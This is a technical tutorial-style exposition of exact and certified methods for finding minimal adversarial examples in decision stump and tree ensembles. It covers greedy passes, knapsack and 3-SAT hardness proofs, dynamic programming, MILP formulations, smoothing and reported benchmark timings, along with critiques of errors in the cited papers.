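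Readers can settle the matter by running the notebook that Andriushchenko and Hein released for their images of minimal examples and comparing its distances with those of an independent solver. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists a solver by Hongge Chen and colleagues that finds exact minimal adversarial examples for boosted trees. It uses a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A stump is a tree with one comparison, so the distances from the notebook and the solver should differ by no more than the small offset.

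### Searching faster

Testing the candidates in ascending order is simple, but bisection over the sorted candidates finds the same stopping point with far fewer sweeps. Bisection takes O(T log² T) time in total if every sweep sorts its thresholds again and O(T log T) if we sort them once.

A single pass over the breakpoints does the job as well. As the radius grows, each feature's interval extends outward in both directions, and its pieces come within reach one at a time. The lowest value so far can change only if the newest piece is lower, so we never have to look at the old pieces again. For each feature we keep three numbers: the value of g_k on the outermost piece reached to the left, the value on the outermost piece reached to the right, and the lowest value so far. The procedure is:

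1. Compute g_k(x_k) for every feature, set all three numbers to it, and add the values up to get the margin.
2. Merge stumps that share a feature and a threshold, and sort the thresholds by their distance from the input.
3. At a threshold above the input, add y·w_r to the right-hand value. At a threshold at or below the input, subtract y·w_r from the left-hand value.
4. If the new value is lower than the feature's lowest value so far, replace that value and reduce the worst-case margin by the difference.
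5. Stop as soon as the worst-case margin is negative. The current breakpoint is the minimal distance.

For the example, the pass looks like this:

| Breakpoint | Threshold crossed | New value | Lowest value, feature 1 | Lowest value, feature 2 | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | none | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.45, downward | 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
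| 0.08 | 0.48, upward | 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.30, downward | 0.55 − 0.8 = −0.25 | −0.2 | −0.25 | −0.45 |

Each step takes constant time, so sorting dominates and finding the minimal distance takes O(T log T) time. Testing a single radius with Algorithm 1 is also O(T log T). The pass needs no offset and returns exactly 0.10. The direction of the last crossing shows whether an input attains this distance, because an upward crossing happens at the breakpoint and a downward crossing happens only beyond it. If several thresholds are at the same distance, we process the upward crossings first.

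Algorithm 2 can stop early because it checks the breakpoints in ascending order. If the label changes at the third breakpoint, it needs only a few sweeps, while bisection may need more. The single pass can also stop early if we keep the thresholds in a heap, a data structure that lets us retrieve the nearest remaining threshold without sorting the rest. Building the heap takes O(T) time, and removing each threshold takes O(log T).

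### Removing needless changes

An adversarial example can be minimal in L-infinity distance and still contain changes that have no effect, because this distance depends only on the largest change. Algorithm 1 makes many such changes because it places each feature at the left end of its interval unless another position gives a strictly lower value. In the example, at a radius of 0.101, it returns (0.399, 0.299), although feature 1 only needs to fall to 0.449.

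The default also shifts features that should not move. If no stump uses a feature, every position is equally good, but the pseudocode still lowers that feature by the full radius. Andriushchenko and Hein trained an ensemble of 83 robust stumps to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in images with 784 pixels. These stumps use at most 83 pixels, so the pseudocode would darken at least 701 pixels that have no effect on the score, and it would push black pixels below the allowed range. The images in the paper show sparse changes, so the program that produced them evidently does not change unused pixels.

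Two steps remove the needless changes. The first step keeps a feature at its original value if that value already gives the lowest contribution within reach, and otherwise moves it to the nearest value that does. This leaves the score unchanged and turns (0.399, 0.299) into (0.449, 0.299).

We can then restore features whose changes lower the margin but aren't needed for the wrong label. Suppose the example had a third feature with a value of 0.50 and one stump, which outputs −0.02 below 0.46 and +0.02 otherwise. The original margin becomes 1.37, and the worst-case margin just beyond radius 0.10 becomes −0.47. Changing feature 1 lowers the margin by 1.0, changing feature 2 by 0.8, and changing feature 3 by only 0.04. The first two changes together lower it by 1.8, which is more than 1.37, so feature 3 can return to its original value.

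We sort the features by how much each can lower the margin within the minimal radius, then apply the reductions from largest to smallest until the margin is negative. Because the reductions add up, no adversarial example within that radius changes fewer features. An example at a larger radius may change fewer.

### More than two labels

With K labels, the classifier computes one score F_c(x) for each label c and chooses the label with the highest score. An input with true label y is safe within radius r if F_y stays above every other score, so the worst-case margin becomes the smallest value of F_y(x + δ) − F_c(x + δ) over all wrong labels c and all allowed changes δ.

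Andriushchenko and Hein observe that for each wrong label this difference is also a stump ensemble. If every label has T stumps, the difference consists of the true label's T stumps and the wrong label's T stumps with their signs reversed. We can run Algorithm 1 once for each of the K − 1 wrong labels and take the smallest result. The two minima can be taken in either order, so the answer is still exact. For ten digits, this means nine runs with 2T stumps each.

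We find the minimal distance the same way, by computing the distance at which each wrong label's score first exceeds the true label's and taking the smallest.

This method applies when the attacker will accept any wrong label. Targeting a particular label is harder because it must outscore all the other labels at the same input. The change to a feature that helps most against one label may hurt against another, so the problem no longer splits into a separate one for each feature.

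Even with three labels, the targeted problem can encode the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums. Each number a_k gets its own feature, with one threshold within reach. The true label's score S is the sum of the numbers, and crossing a feature's threshold flips the sign of its number. A rival label scores −S, and the target always scores 0.5. The target has the highest score only if S and −S are both below 0.5. Since S is a whole number, it must then be zero, so the signs divide the list into two groups with equal sums. No known method solves the partition problem quickly for every list when the numbers are large.

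### Running times against a MILP solver

The MILP that Kantchelian and colleagues devised for tree ensembles could already compute exact answers for stumps before this method existed. The reviewer suspected that it might run quickly on stumps and asked for a comparison. Andriushchenko and Hein then timed both methods on computing the exact robust test error over a full test set, using stumps they had trained for robustness.

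| Dataset | Test inputs | Stumps | MILP solver | Algorithm 1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 137 | 2 | 0.1 s | 0.2 ms | 529 |
| diabetes | 154 | 1 | 0.1 s | 0.3 ms | 393 |
| cod-rna | 271,617 | 16 | 6.5 min | 69 ms | 5,655 |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 2,027 | 274 | 37.7 s | 0.14 s | 267 |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 1,990 | 83 | 14.5 s | 48 ms | 302 |
| Sandals or sneakers | 2,000 | 174 | 23.9 s | 91 ms | 260 |
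| Traffic signs: speed limit 100 or roadworks | 1,380 | 109 | 8.1 s | 0.10 s | 80 |
| Traffic signs: speed limit 30 or 70 | 930 | 227 | 20.9 s | 0.47 s | 45 |

Algorithm 1 was faster on every dataset, but the reviewer's suspicion was also right. The general solver took 6.5 minutes on cod-rna because the test set is large, at only about 1.4 ms per input. On the six models with more than two stumps, it took between 0.05 and 0.1 ms per stump and input, with no sign of exponential growth. The general solver is usable for a few thousand inputs and a few hundred stumps. Algorithm 1 matters more when the calculation has to be repeated many times, as in robust training.

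These times are for testing one fixed radius, not for finding minimal examples. For the 274 stumps that separate 1s from 5s, Algorithm 2 may need 275 sweeps per input. One sweep over the whole test set takes 0.14 seconds, so the full search could take up to 39 seconds, about as long as the MILP solver took to test a single radius. Bisection needs at most nine sweeps, or about 1.3 seconds.

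## How the choice of distance changes the difficulty for stumps

The exact calculation for stumps works because the L-infinity distance limits each feature separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analyzed other distances in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*. For any p above 0, the L_p distance of a change δ is (|δ_1|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p), so L1 and L2 are the cases p = 1 and p = 2.

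| Distance | What the attacker's limit applies to | Exact test of one radius, for T stumps and d features |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | the change to each feature separately | O(T log T) |
| L0 | the number of changed features | O(T + d log d) |
| L_p with p strictly between 0 and infinity | the sum of all changes, each raised to the power p | NP-complete |

A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for solving every case would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. The problem here is deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius. The difficulty comes from adding up the outputs of many stumps. For a single decision tree, Wang and colleagues show that measuring the distance to each leaf's box is enough to solve it under any of these distances.

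From here on, the example has three features with one stump each. Every threshold lies above the input's value, and the true label is +1.

| Feature | Distance to the threshold | Output below the threshold | Output from the threshold up | Margin reduction from crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.06 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.09 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The starting margin is 0.25 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.05.

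### Counting changed features

Under the L0 distance, a changed feature can take any value in its allowed range. For each feature, we find the largest margin reduction over that range. We then apply these reductions from largest to smallest until the margin is zero or negative. The number of features changed is the minimal L0 distance.

In the example, changing feature 3 leaves a margin of 0.05, and changing feature 2 as well brings it to −0.55. The minimal L0 distance is 2.

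This is exact because the margin is a sum of per-feature contributions. Changing k features lowers the margin by at most the sum of their largest reductions, and that sum is largest for the first k features in the sorted list. Setting those k features to their worst values lowers the margin by the full sum.

Kantchelian and colleagues use a similar greedy search as a heuristic attack on tree ensembles, changing the single best feature at each step. For deeper trees, the search can miss the minimal adversarial example because the effect of changing one feature may depend on the values of others.

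Wang and colleagues ran the L0 test on ensembles of 20 stumps trained for L-infinity robustness with the method of Andriushchenko and Hein. The test took between 0.5 and 12 milliseconds per input. When the attacker could change one feature, the robust test error was 4.5% for handwritten 1s and 5s, 16.4% for sandals and sneakers, 26.4% for handwritten 2s and 6s, 95.6% for the breast-cancer data, and 100% for the diabetes data. Training the breast-cancer ensemble against small changes to every feature gave it almost no protection against a large change to one, even though its robust test error was only 10.9% at an L-infinity radius of 0.3.

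### One budget for all features

Under the L1 distance, all features share one budget, so changing one feature leaves less for the others. In the example, the attacker must cross at least two thresholds to change the label, and any combination of two or three is enough.

| Thresholds crossed | Margin | L1 distance | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −0.05 | 0.11 | 0.078 | 0.06 |
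| 1 and 3 | −0.45 | 0.14 | 0.103 | 0.09 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.55 | 0.15 | 0.108 | 0.09 |
| all three | −1.05 | 0.20 | 0.119 | 0.09 |

The minimal L1 distance is 0.11, and the minimal L-infinity distance is 0.06.

Sorting no longer finds the L1 minimum. For example, suppose the attacker starts with the feature that lowers the margin most per unit of distance. This is feature 3, which lowers it by about 11.1 per unit, compared with 10 for features 1 and 2. That leaves a margin of 0.05, so the attacker must cross another threshold. Even using the remaining feature that needs the smaller change, the total distance is 0.14, which is 27% more than the minimum.

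The greedy order also gives a lower bound on the minimal distance. Suppose the attacker could move a feature part of the way to its threshold and get a proportional part of the reduction. The best attack would then move feature 3 all the way and feature 1 a tenth of the way, for a distance of 0.095. A real attacker has fewer options, so the minimal distance is at least 0.095.

### The reduction from the knapsack problem

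To prove that the general case is hard, Wang and colleagues show that a fast exact test for stumps would also solve the knapsack problem. In this problem there are T items, each with a weight w_i and a value v_i, and the question is whether some selection weighs at most C and is worth at least D. Any such question can be turned into a question about stumps:

1. Give each item its own feature and one stump on that feature.
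2. Put the threshold at a distance of w_i^(1/p) above the input's value. Crossing it then adds exactly w_i to the sum of p-th powers.
3. Let the stump output D/T below the threshold and D/T − v_i from the threshold up. The starting margin is D, and crossing the threshold lowers it by v_i.
4. Set the radius to C^(1/p), so that the sum of p-th powers may be at most C.

An adversarial example exists within this radius exactly when some selection of items weighs at most C and is worth at least D. If there is such an example, the items whose thresholds it crosses weigh at most C in total, and they are worth at least D because crossing those thresholds brought a margin of D down to zero or below. Conversely, if such a selection exists, moving each selected item's feature exactly to its threshold produces an adversarial example within the radius.

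The printed proof is slightly imprecise about boundary cases. It requires a strictly negative margin and a value strictly above the threshold, which excludes selections that meet a limit exactly. The version above includes them by counting a zero margin as a failure and an input on the threshold as having crossed it.

The problem stays hard even when every crossing reduces the margin by about the same amount per unit of distance. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) prove this for the L1 distance in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, using stumps whose margin reductions almost equal their distances. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Their extension to larger p, which raises the numbers and the target to the power p, does not work as printed. With the numbers 1 and 2 and the target 3, the answer should be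 yes, but for p = 2 the stumps can contribute at most 1 + 4 = 5, short of the required 9. Taking roots of the distances instead, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this error.

The difficulty disappears if every stump has its own feature and all crossings lower the margin by the same amount, because the attacker should then take the nearest thresholds first. Calzavara and colleagues make a similar point about majority votes, where the attacker should target the trees that need the smallest changes. In a boosted ensemble, attacks change the score by different amounts, so the best combination is harder to find.

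### A table of budgets

Knapsack problems with small whole numbers are easy to solve by dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from a table of smaller problems. Wang and colleagues adapt this method to stumps. Let D_j(a) be the lowest total contribution that features 1 to j can reach with a budget of a, and let C_j(b) be the lowest contribution that feature j can reach within distance b. Then

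D_{j+1}(a) = min over b from 0 to a of [ D_j(a − b) + C_{j+1}(b) ]

The formula covers every way of dividing the budget between the new feature and the earlier ones. The table below shows the margins for the example in steps of 0.01, with features the programme has not yet processed kept at their original values.

| L1 budget | Feature 1 only | Features 1 and 2 | All three features |
|---|---|---|---|
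| 0 to 0.04 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.09 and 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.11 to 0.13 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.14 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −0.45 |

The last column first becomes negative at a budget of 0.11, which is the minimal distance. The best attack at 0.10 uses feature 3, but at 0.11 the programme replaces it with features 1 and 2. The greedy rule could not make this swap.

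A feature with several thresholds gives the attacker several options, but the attacker can use only one. In the earlier example with four stumps, feature 2 could lower the margin by 0.3 at a distance of 0.08 or by 0.8 at a distance of 0.10, but the two reductions can't be added to get 1.1. The function C_j accounts for this by keeping only the best option within each distance. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) uses a counting version of the same problem, called multi-choice knapsack, to answer questions about how additive models reach their decisions.

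### Rounding the budget

Crossing distances rarely fall on a grid, so the programme rounds each one down to a whole number of steps of size ν. (Wang and colleagues' formula does this by giving back one step of budget for each feature.) Every combination of crossings within the attacker's true budget therefore still fits the rounded budget, but some combinations that exceed the true budget may fit as well. As a result, the computed margin is never higher than the true worst-case margin, and if it is positive, it certifies the radius.

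If the computed margin is zero or negative, there may still be no adversarial example within the radius. With steps of 0.02, the three distances in the example round down to 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08. The rounded distances for features 1 and 2 add up to 0.10, so the programme certifies only radii below 0.10. With steps of 0.04, it certifies only radii below 0.08. Both values are lower bounds on the minimal distance of 0.11.

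The same run also gives an upper bound. The combination that the programme selects does change the label, so it gives a real adversarial example, whose unrounded distance is the bound. Rounding takes less than ν off each crossing, so if the example changes k features, its distance exceeds the lower bound by less than kν. In both runs above, the programme selects features 1 and 2, which give a true distance of 0.11.

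The programme is exact if every crossing distance is a whole number of steps. Calzavara and colleagues achieve this by multiplying the distances by a power of ten that removes the decimals. Each additional decimal place multiplies the number of steps by ten, so the table can become very large, which is why the method can be exact without contradicting the hardness result.

For L2, the budget has to be measured in squared distances, because these add up across features. Wang and colleagues print the formula with plain distances, which is correct only for L1. At an L2 radius of 0.08, their formula would rule out changing features 1 and 2 together, because 0.05 + 0.06 is more than 0.08, and so would certify a radius that contains an adversarial example. Squaring also doubles the number of decimals. If distances have three decimals, a radius of 0.1 takes 100 steps under L1 and 10,000 under L2.

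Another option is to index the table by margin reduction and store the smallest distance that achieves each one. The stumps' outputs must be multiples of a common unit, but the distances can be any numbers, and the result is the exact minimal distance. In the example, the three reductions are 5, 6 and 10 units of 0.1. The attacker needs at least 11 units, and the smallest distance that achieves this is 0.11.

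### How close the bound came in experiments

Wang and colleagues compared their rounded programme with the exact MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues on the same 20-stump ensembles.

| Dataset | L1 radius | Step size | Exact robust test error | Upper bound from the programme | MILP time per input | Programme time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 0.01 | 10.94% | 10.94% | 30 ms | 0.25 ms |
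| diabetes | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 35.06% | 35.06% | 17 ms | 0.4 ms |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 0.005 | 10.45% | 10.55% | 105 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 3.30% | 3.35% | 110 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 9.64% | 9.69% | 99 ms | 1.2 ms |

The image test sets contain about 2,000 images each, so the programme failed to certify only one or two safe images per set. It was also roughly 40 to 120 times as fast as the MILP solver.

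This is good evidence that rounding does little harm at these settings, but the settings were easy. With 20 stumps, at most 20 features can affect the prediction, and the exact solver took only about a tenth of a second. The experiment also tested only one radius per dataset, so it does not measure how far the lower bounds fall short of the minimal distances. At least one figure also looks wrong, because an L1 ball fits inside the L-infinity ball of the same radius, so robust test error cannot be higher under L1. For 2s and 6s, Wang and colleagues report 9.64% under L1 and 8.63% under L-infinity, both at radius 0.3 and supposedly for the same model.

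Wang and colleagues also used the programme to train stumps directly for L1 robustness. On the breast-cancer data, at an L1 radius of 1.0, exact robust test error was 99.3% after L-infinity training and 35.8% after L1 training. For 2s and 6s at the same radius, switching to L1 training reduced exact robust test error from 44.2% to 33.5% but raised ordinary test error from 3.9% to 7.7%.

### Later methods

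Calzavara and colleagues make the exact programme practical by restricting the model. Their training method keeps the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature more than two radii apart, so an attacker can exploit each feature in only one tree. The restriction is meant for deeper trees, for which even the L0 problem is hard. Stumps do not need it, because we can group them by feature. On 500 test inputs from each of three datasets, their L1 test took 3 to 8 seconds, while the MILP solver took 37 to 424 seconds on ordinary ensembles of the same size.

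Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, change the classifier instead. They add random noise to the input and use the label that the stump ensemble gives most often. If the correct label has probability q under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier is safe within an L2 radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(q), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For q = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.64.

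Smoothing methods usually estimate q from many random samples, so their certificates hold only with high probability. For stumps, independent noise on each feature makes the features' contributions independent, so a dynamic programme can compute q exactly. The method rounds the stumps' outputs to a grid when building the model, so the certificate is exact for the model in use. Certifying about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds.

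For 2s and 6s, Horváth and colleagues certified 89.6% of test images at an L2 radius of 0.8, compared with 23.0% for Wang and colleagues. At an L1 radius of 1.0, the figures were 94.1% and 66.5%. Horváth and colleagues attribute the gains to stronger certificates, but the L1 gain must come from the models, because Wang and colleagues had computed their L1 figure with the exact MILP.

The method can also cover changes to categorical features, such as a person's occupation, by adding the greedy L0 calculation. On the Adult dataset of census records, accuracy averaged over the two classes was 77.5% without an attack. The certified average was 61.7% when an attacker could change any one categorical feature and move the numerical features by an L2 distance of up to 0.25.

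These certificates all apply to the smoothed classifier, which can assign different labels from the original ensemble, so they do not bound the original ensemble's minimal distance. For that distance, the options are still the rounded programme and an exact method that may take exponential time.

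## Exact minimal examples for tree ensembles

The minimal adversarial distance is easy to compute exactly for a single decision tree of any depth. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so the minimal distance is the distance from the original input to the nearest box with the other label.

The example from here on uses two trees, A and B, and the input (0.40, 0.60) with true label +1.

| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Output |
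|---|---|---|
| a₁ | feature 1 below 0.6 and feature 2 below 0.45 | −0.2 |
| a₂ | feature 1 below 0.6 and feature 2 at least 0.45 | +1 |
| a₃ | feature 1 at least 0.6 | −1 |
| b₁ | feature 2 below 0.9 and feature 1 below 0.3 | −0.6 |
| b₂ | feature 2 below 0.9 and feature 1 at least 0.3 | +0.5 |
| b₃ | feature 2 at least 0.9 | −0.3 |

If tree A is the whole classifier, the input reaches leaf a₂ and gets the right label. Lowering feature 2 by just over 0.15 moves the input to a₁, and raising feature 1 by 0.20 moves it to a₃. The minimal distance is therefore 0.15 under the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

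We find the boxes by starting at the root with the whole input space and cutting it at each comparison on the way down. Measuring the distance to each of n leaves over d features takes time proportional to n·d. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) removes the factor d by keeping only one box and one running distance during the traversal. Each step down the tree changes the interval of a single feature, so for L2 we subtract that feature's old squared distance from the total and add the new one.

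### Why sums of trees are hard

With both trees, the input's margin is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. For stumps, we could split the margin into one term per feature and minimise each term separately. We can't do that here because the effect of changing feature 2 depends on feature 1. Lowering feature 2 below 0.45 normally reduces the margin by 1.2, but it has no effect once feature 1 has risen to 0.6, because tree A then doesn't test feature 2.

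Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete with a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has yes-or-no variables and a list of clauses such as "x₀ or not x₁ or x₂", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. A problem with m clauses becomes a tree ensemble as follows:

1. Each variable becomes a feature, and a value above 0.5 means "true".
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables one after another. Only one path makes the clause false. In the clause above, it is the path where x₀ is false, x₁ is true and x₂ is false.
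3. The leaf at the end of that path outputs −m, and the tree's other leaves output +1.

The score is m if an assignment makes every clause true, and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if it makes any clause false. So an input with a positive score exists exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

The proof doesn't use distance, so for an input with a negative score, it can be hard to tell whether an adversarial example exists at any distance. For stumps this is easy, because we can set every feature to its worst value.

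The problem is already hard for trees of depth two. Let each tree output 1 if a two-variable clause is true and 0 otherwise, and subtract a constant so that the total score is positive exactly when at least K clauses are true. Finding an input with a positive score then means finding an assignment that makes at least K clauses true. This is the MAX-2-SAT problem, which is also NP-complete.

However, hard cases need both many trees and many features. If the number of trees is fixed, the number of leaf combinations grows only polynomially with the size of the trees, and the same is true of the number of boxes if the number of features is fixed. The proof also uses artificial ensembles, and trained ones may be easier. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) and solved it with a general-purpose solver.

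### Writing the ensemble as a MILP

The first group of variables records the result of each comparison. In the example, p₁ is 1 if feature 1 is below 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and p₂ is defined the same way for the threshold 0.6. For feature 2, q₁ and q₂ correspond to the thresholds 0.45 and 0.9. Nodes that make the same comparison share one variable.

These variables can't take every combination of values. If feature 1 is below 0.3, it is also below 0.6, so we add the ordering constraint p₁ ≤ p₂. Likewise, we add q₁ ≤ q₂. A feature with K thresholds needs K − 1 such constraints, which leave one combination for each of its K + 1 intervals. Here they reduce 16 combinations to nine, one for each box.

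The second group has one variable per leaf, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. In each tree these variables add up to 1. At the root of tree A, feature 1 is below 0.6 exactly when the input ends up in a₁ or a₂, so

a₁ + a₂ = p₂ = 1 − a₃

Nodes further down need a weaker constraint, because the input may never get there. For the comparison on feature 2 in tree A, it is

a₁ ≤ q₁ ≤ 1 − a₂

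If the input reaches a₁, q₁ must be 1, and if it reaches a₂, q₁ must be 0. If it reaches a₃, q₁ can be either.

The leaf variables can take any value from 0 to 1, because the constraints force them to be integers once the comparison variables are. For example, p₂ = 1 forces a₃ to be 0, and q₁ = 0 forces a₁ to be 0, so a₂ must be 1. The solver therefore has to try out values for fewer variables.

Another constraint requires the label to change. Since the true label is +1, the sum of the leaf outputs, each multiplied by its leaf variable, must be zero or negative.

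That leaves the distance. Feature 1 has to fall by 0.1 to get below 0.3 or rise by 0.2 to reach 0.6, so its change is 0.1·p₁ + 0.2·(1 − p₂). The complete program for the L1 distance is:

minimise 0.1·p₁ + 0.2·(1 − p₂) + 0.15·q₁ + 0.3·(1 − q₂)

subject to

- p₁ ≤ p₂ and q₁ ≤ q₂
- a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 1
- a₁ + a₂ = p₂ and b₁ + b₂ = q₂
- a₁ ≤ q₁ ≤ 1 − a₂ and b₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − b₂
- −0.2·a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − 0.6·b₁ + 0.5·b₂ − 0.3·b₃ ≤ 0
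- p₁, p₂, q₁ and q₂ are 0 or 1, and the leaf variables lie between 0 and 1

Only the objective depends on the distance.

| Distance | What the program minimises |
|---|---|
| L0 | p₁ + (1 − p₂) + q₁ + (1 − q₂) |
| L1 | 0.1·p₁ + 0.2·(1 − p₂) + 0.15·q₁ + 0.3·(1 − q₂) |
| L2 (squared) | 0.01·p₁ + 0.04·(1 − p₂) + 0.0225·q₁ + 0.09·(1 − q₂) |
| L-infinity | a new variable t, with 0.1·p₁ + 0.2·(1 − p₂) ≤ t and 0.15·q₁ + 0.3·(1 − q₂) ≤ t |

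If a feature has several thresholds on the same side of the input, each weight is how much crossing that threshold adds to the perturbation size after crossing the previous one. For thresholds at distances 0.1 and 0.25, the weights are 0.1 and 0.15 for L1, 0.01 and 0.0525 for squared L2, and 1 and 0 for L0.

The worked example in Kantchelian and colleagues has two slips. One leaf outputs 1 in the figure's caption but −1 in the constraint, and the final program omits one of the three comparison variables from the list of those that must be 0 or 1. Neither slip changes the answer.

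### Solving the example

A MILP solver uses a method called branch and bound. It first drops the requirement that variables be whole numbers. This relaxed problem is quick to solve, and its minimum can't be higher than the true one, because dropping a requirement only adds options. If the solution has fractional variables, the solver picks one and creates two sub-problems, with that variable set to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It discards any sub-problem that has no solution or whose relaxed minimum is no better than the best adversarial example found so far.

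For the L1 distance, the search looks like this:

| Variables set so far | Relaxed minimum | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.144 | p₂ is 0.56, so split on p₂ |
| p₂ = 0 | 0.20 | all variables are whole: an adversarial example at distance 0.20 |
| p₂ = 1 | 0.15 | q₁ is 0.33, so split on q₁ |
| p₂ = 1, q₁ = 0 | no solution | abandon |
| p₂ = 1, q₁ = 1 | 0.177 | p₁ is 0.27, so split on p₁ |
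| p₂ = 1, q₁ = 1, p₁ = 0 | no solution | abandon |
| p₂ = 1, q₁ = 1, p₁ = 1 | 0.25 | worse than 0.20, so abandon |

No sub-problems remain, so the minimal L1 distance is 0.20, and the input (0.60, 0.60) attains it. The second row gives this adversarial example, and the other rows together certify that no closer one exists.

A solver that runs out of time still gives an upper and a lower bound on the minimal distance. After the third row, for instance, the best example found is at distance 0.20 and the only open sub-problem has a relaxed minimum of 0.15, so the minimal distance is between 0.15 and 0.20.

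This works well only if the relaxed minimum is close to the true one. If it is too low, the solver can't discard sub-problems that won't lead to a better solution. Many MILPs use very large constants to switch constraints on and off, which tends to make the relaxation loose. Kantchelian and colleagues designed their constraints to avoid such constants.

The same search under the other distances gives these results:

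| Distance | Minimal distance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | raise feature 1 to 0.6 |
| L1 | 0.20 | raise feature 1 to 0.6 |
| L2 | about 0.18 | lower feature 1 below 0.3 and feature 2 below 0.45 |
| L-infinity | 0.15 | lower feature 1 below 0.3 and feature 2 below 0.45 |

The last two rows need both changes. Lowering only feature 1 leaves a margin of 0.4, and lowering only feature 2 leaves 0.3.

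### The guard value and links between features

The L2 and L-infinity distances in the example are infimums, because both features have to go below a threshold and not just reach it. A MILP solver can't handle "just below", so Kantchelian and colleagues place the feature 10⁻⁴ below the threshold. They chose this guard value to be about as large as the solver's numerical tolerance, since the solver might not notice a much smaller step. (Their printed formula subtracts the guard value from the distance when it should add it. The predicted labels stay correct, and the L1 distance comes out only 0.0001 too small for each lowered feature.)

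A guard of 0.0001 is negligible next to a minimal distance of 0.15, but some models are far more fragile. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, looked for the radius at which a random forest would fail on a tenth of the inputs it had classified correctly. On a card fraud dataset, that radius was about 0.00015. The guard would then be a large part of the computed distance, so we would have to rescale the features or subtract the guard afterwards.

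Excluding impossible inputs, such as a payment from two countries at once, takes one more constraint. If there are K country features, let p_i be 1 if feature i is below 0.5. Exactly K − 1 of the features are then below 0.5, which gives the constraint

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K = K − 1

Changing the country now switches one feature off and another on, so it counts as two changes under the L0 distance. Giving each of these features a weight of one half makes the change count as one.

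*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses the same MILP on random forests and boosted trees that detect attacks in network traffic. Its attacker can change only some of the features, and integer features must stay integers. Where features record the minimum, mean and maximum of the same quantity, the minimum may not exceed the mean, and the mean must be below the maximum. These ordering constraints also affect the distance, because an attack that raises a minimum above the current mean must raise the mean too, even if no threshold requires it. The program therefore needs variables for the feature values as well as for the comparisons.

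### Testing one radius at a time

Andriushchenko and Hein changed the MILP to test a fixed L-infinity radius instead of minimising the distance, which made computing the robust test error about 100 times faster on average.

They don't break the gain down, but the small example suggests where it comes from. A fixed radius settles most of the variables. At radius 0.12, the only threshold within reach is the one at 0.3 on feature 1, so p₂ and q₂ must be 1 and q₁ must be 0. The margin is then 1.5 or 0.4, depending on p₁, so the input is safe. At a larger radius such as 0.25, the solver can stop at the first adversarial example it finds. To minimise the distance, it would also have to rule out everything closer.

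Fixed-radius tests can still find the minimal L-infinity distance by bisection over the breakpoints, with about ten tests for a thousand thresholds. If each test were 100 times faster than minimising the distance directly, the whole search would be ten times faster. The gain is probably smaller, since the tests just below the minimal distance are likely to be the slowest. At those radii, many thresholds are within reach but no adversarial example exists.

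### How far exact solving scales

Andriushchenko and Hein report how long the fixed-radius MILP took on full test sets, using boosted trees that they had trained for robustness.

| Dataset | Trees | Test inputs | Total time | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cod-rna | 36 | 271,617 | 31.9 min | 7 ms |
| breast-cancer | 46 | 137 | 5.8 s | 42 ms |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 88 | 1,990 | 2.6 min | 78 ms |
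| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 126 | 2,027 | 3.7 min | 110 ms |
| Clothing, ten labels | 52 per label | 10,000 | 3.3 days | 29 s |
| Handwritten digits, ten labels | 37 per label | 10,000 | 5.5 days | 48 s |

An image of a digit took about 600 times as long with ten labels as with the two labels 2 and 6, partly because the solver has to compare the true label with nine others, and each comparison involves the trees of both labels. The ten-label trees were also much larger, with a depth of up to 30 instead of 4. If minimising the distance takes 100 times as long, finding the minimal example for all 10,000 digits would take about a year and a half.

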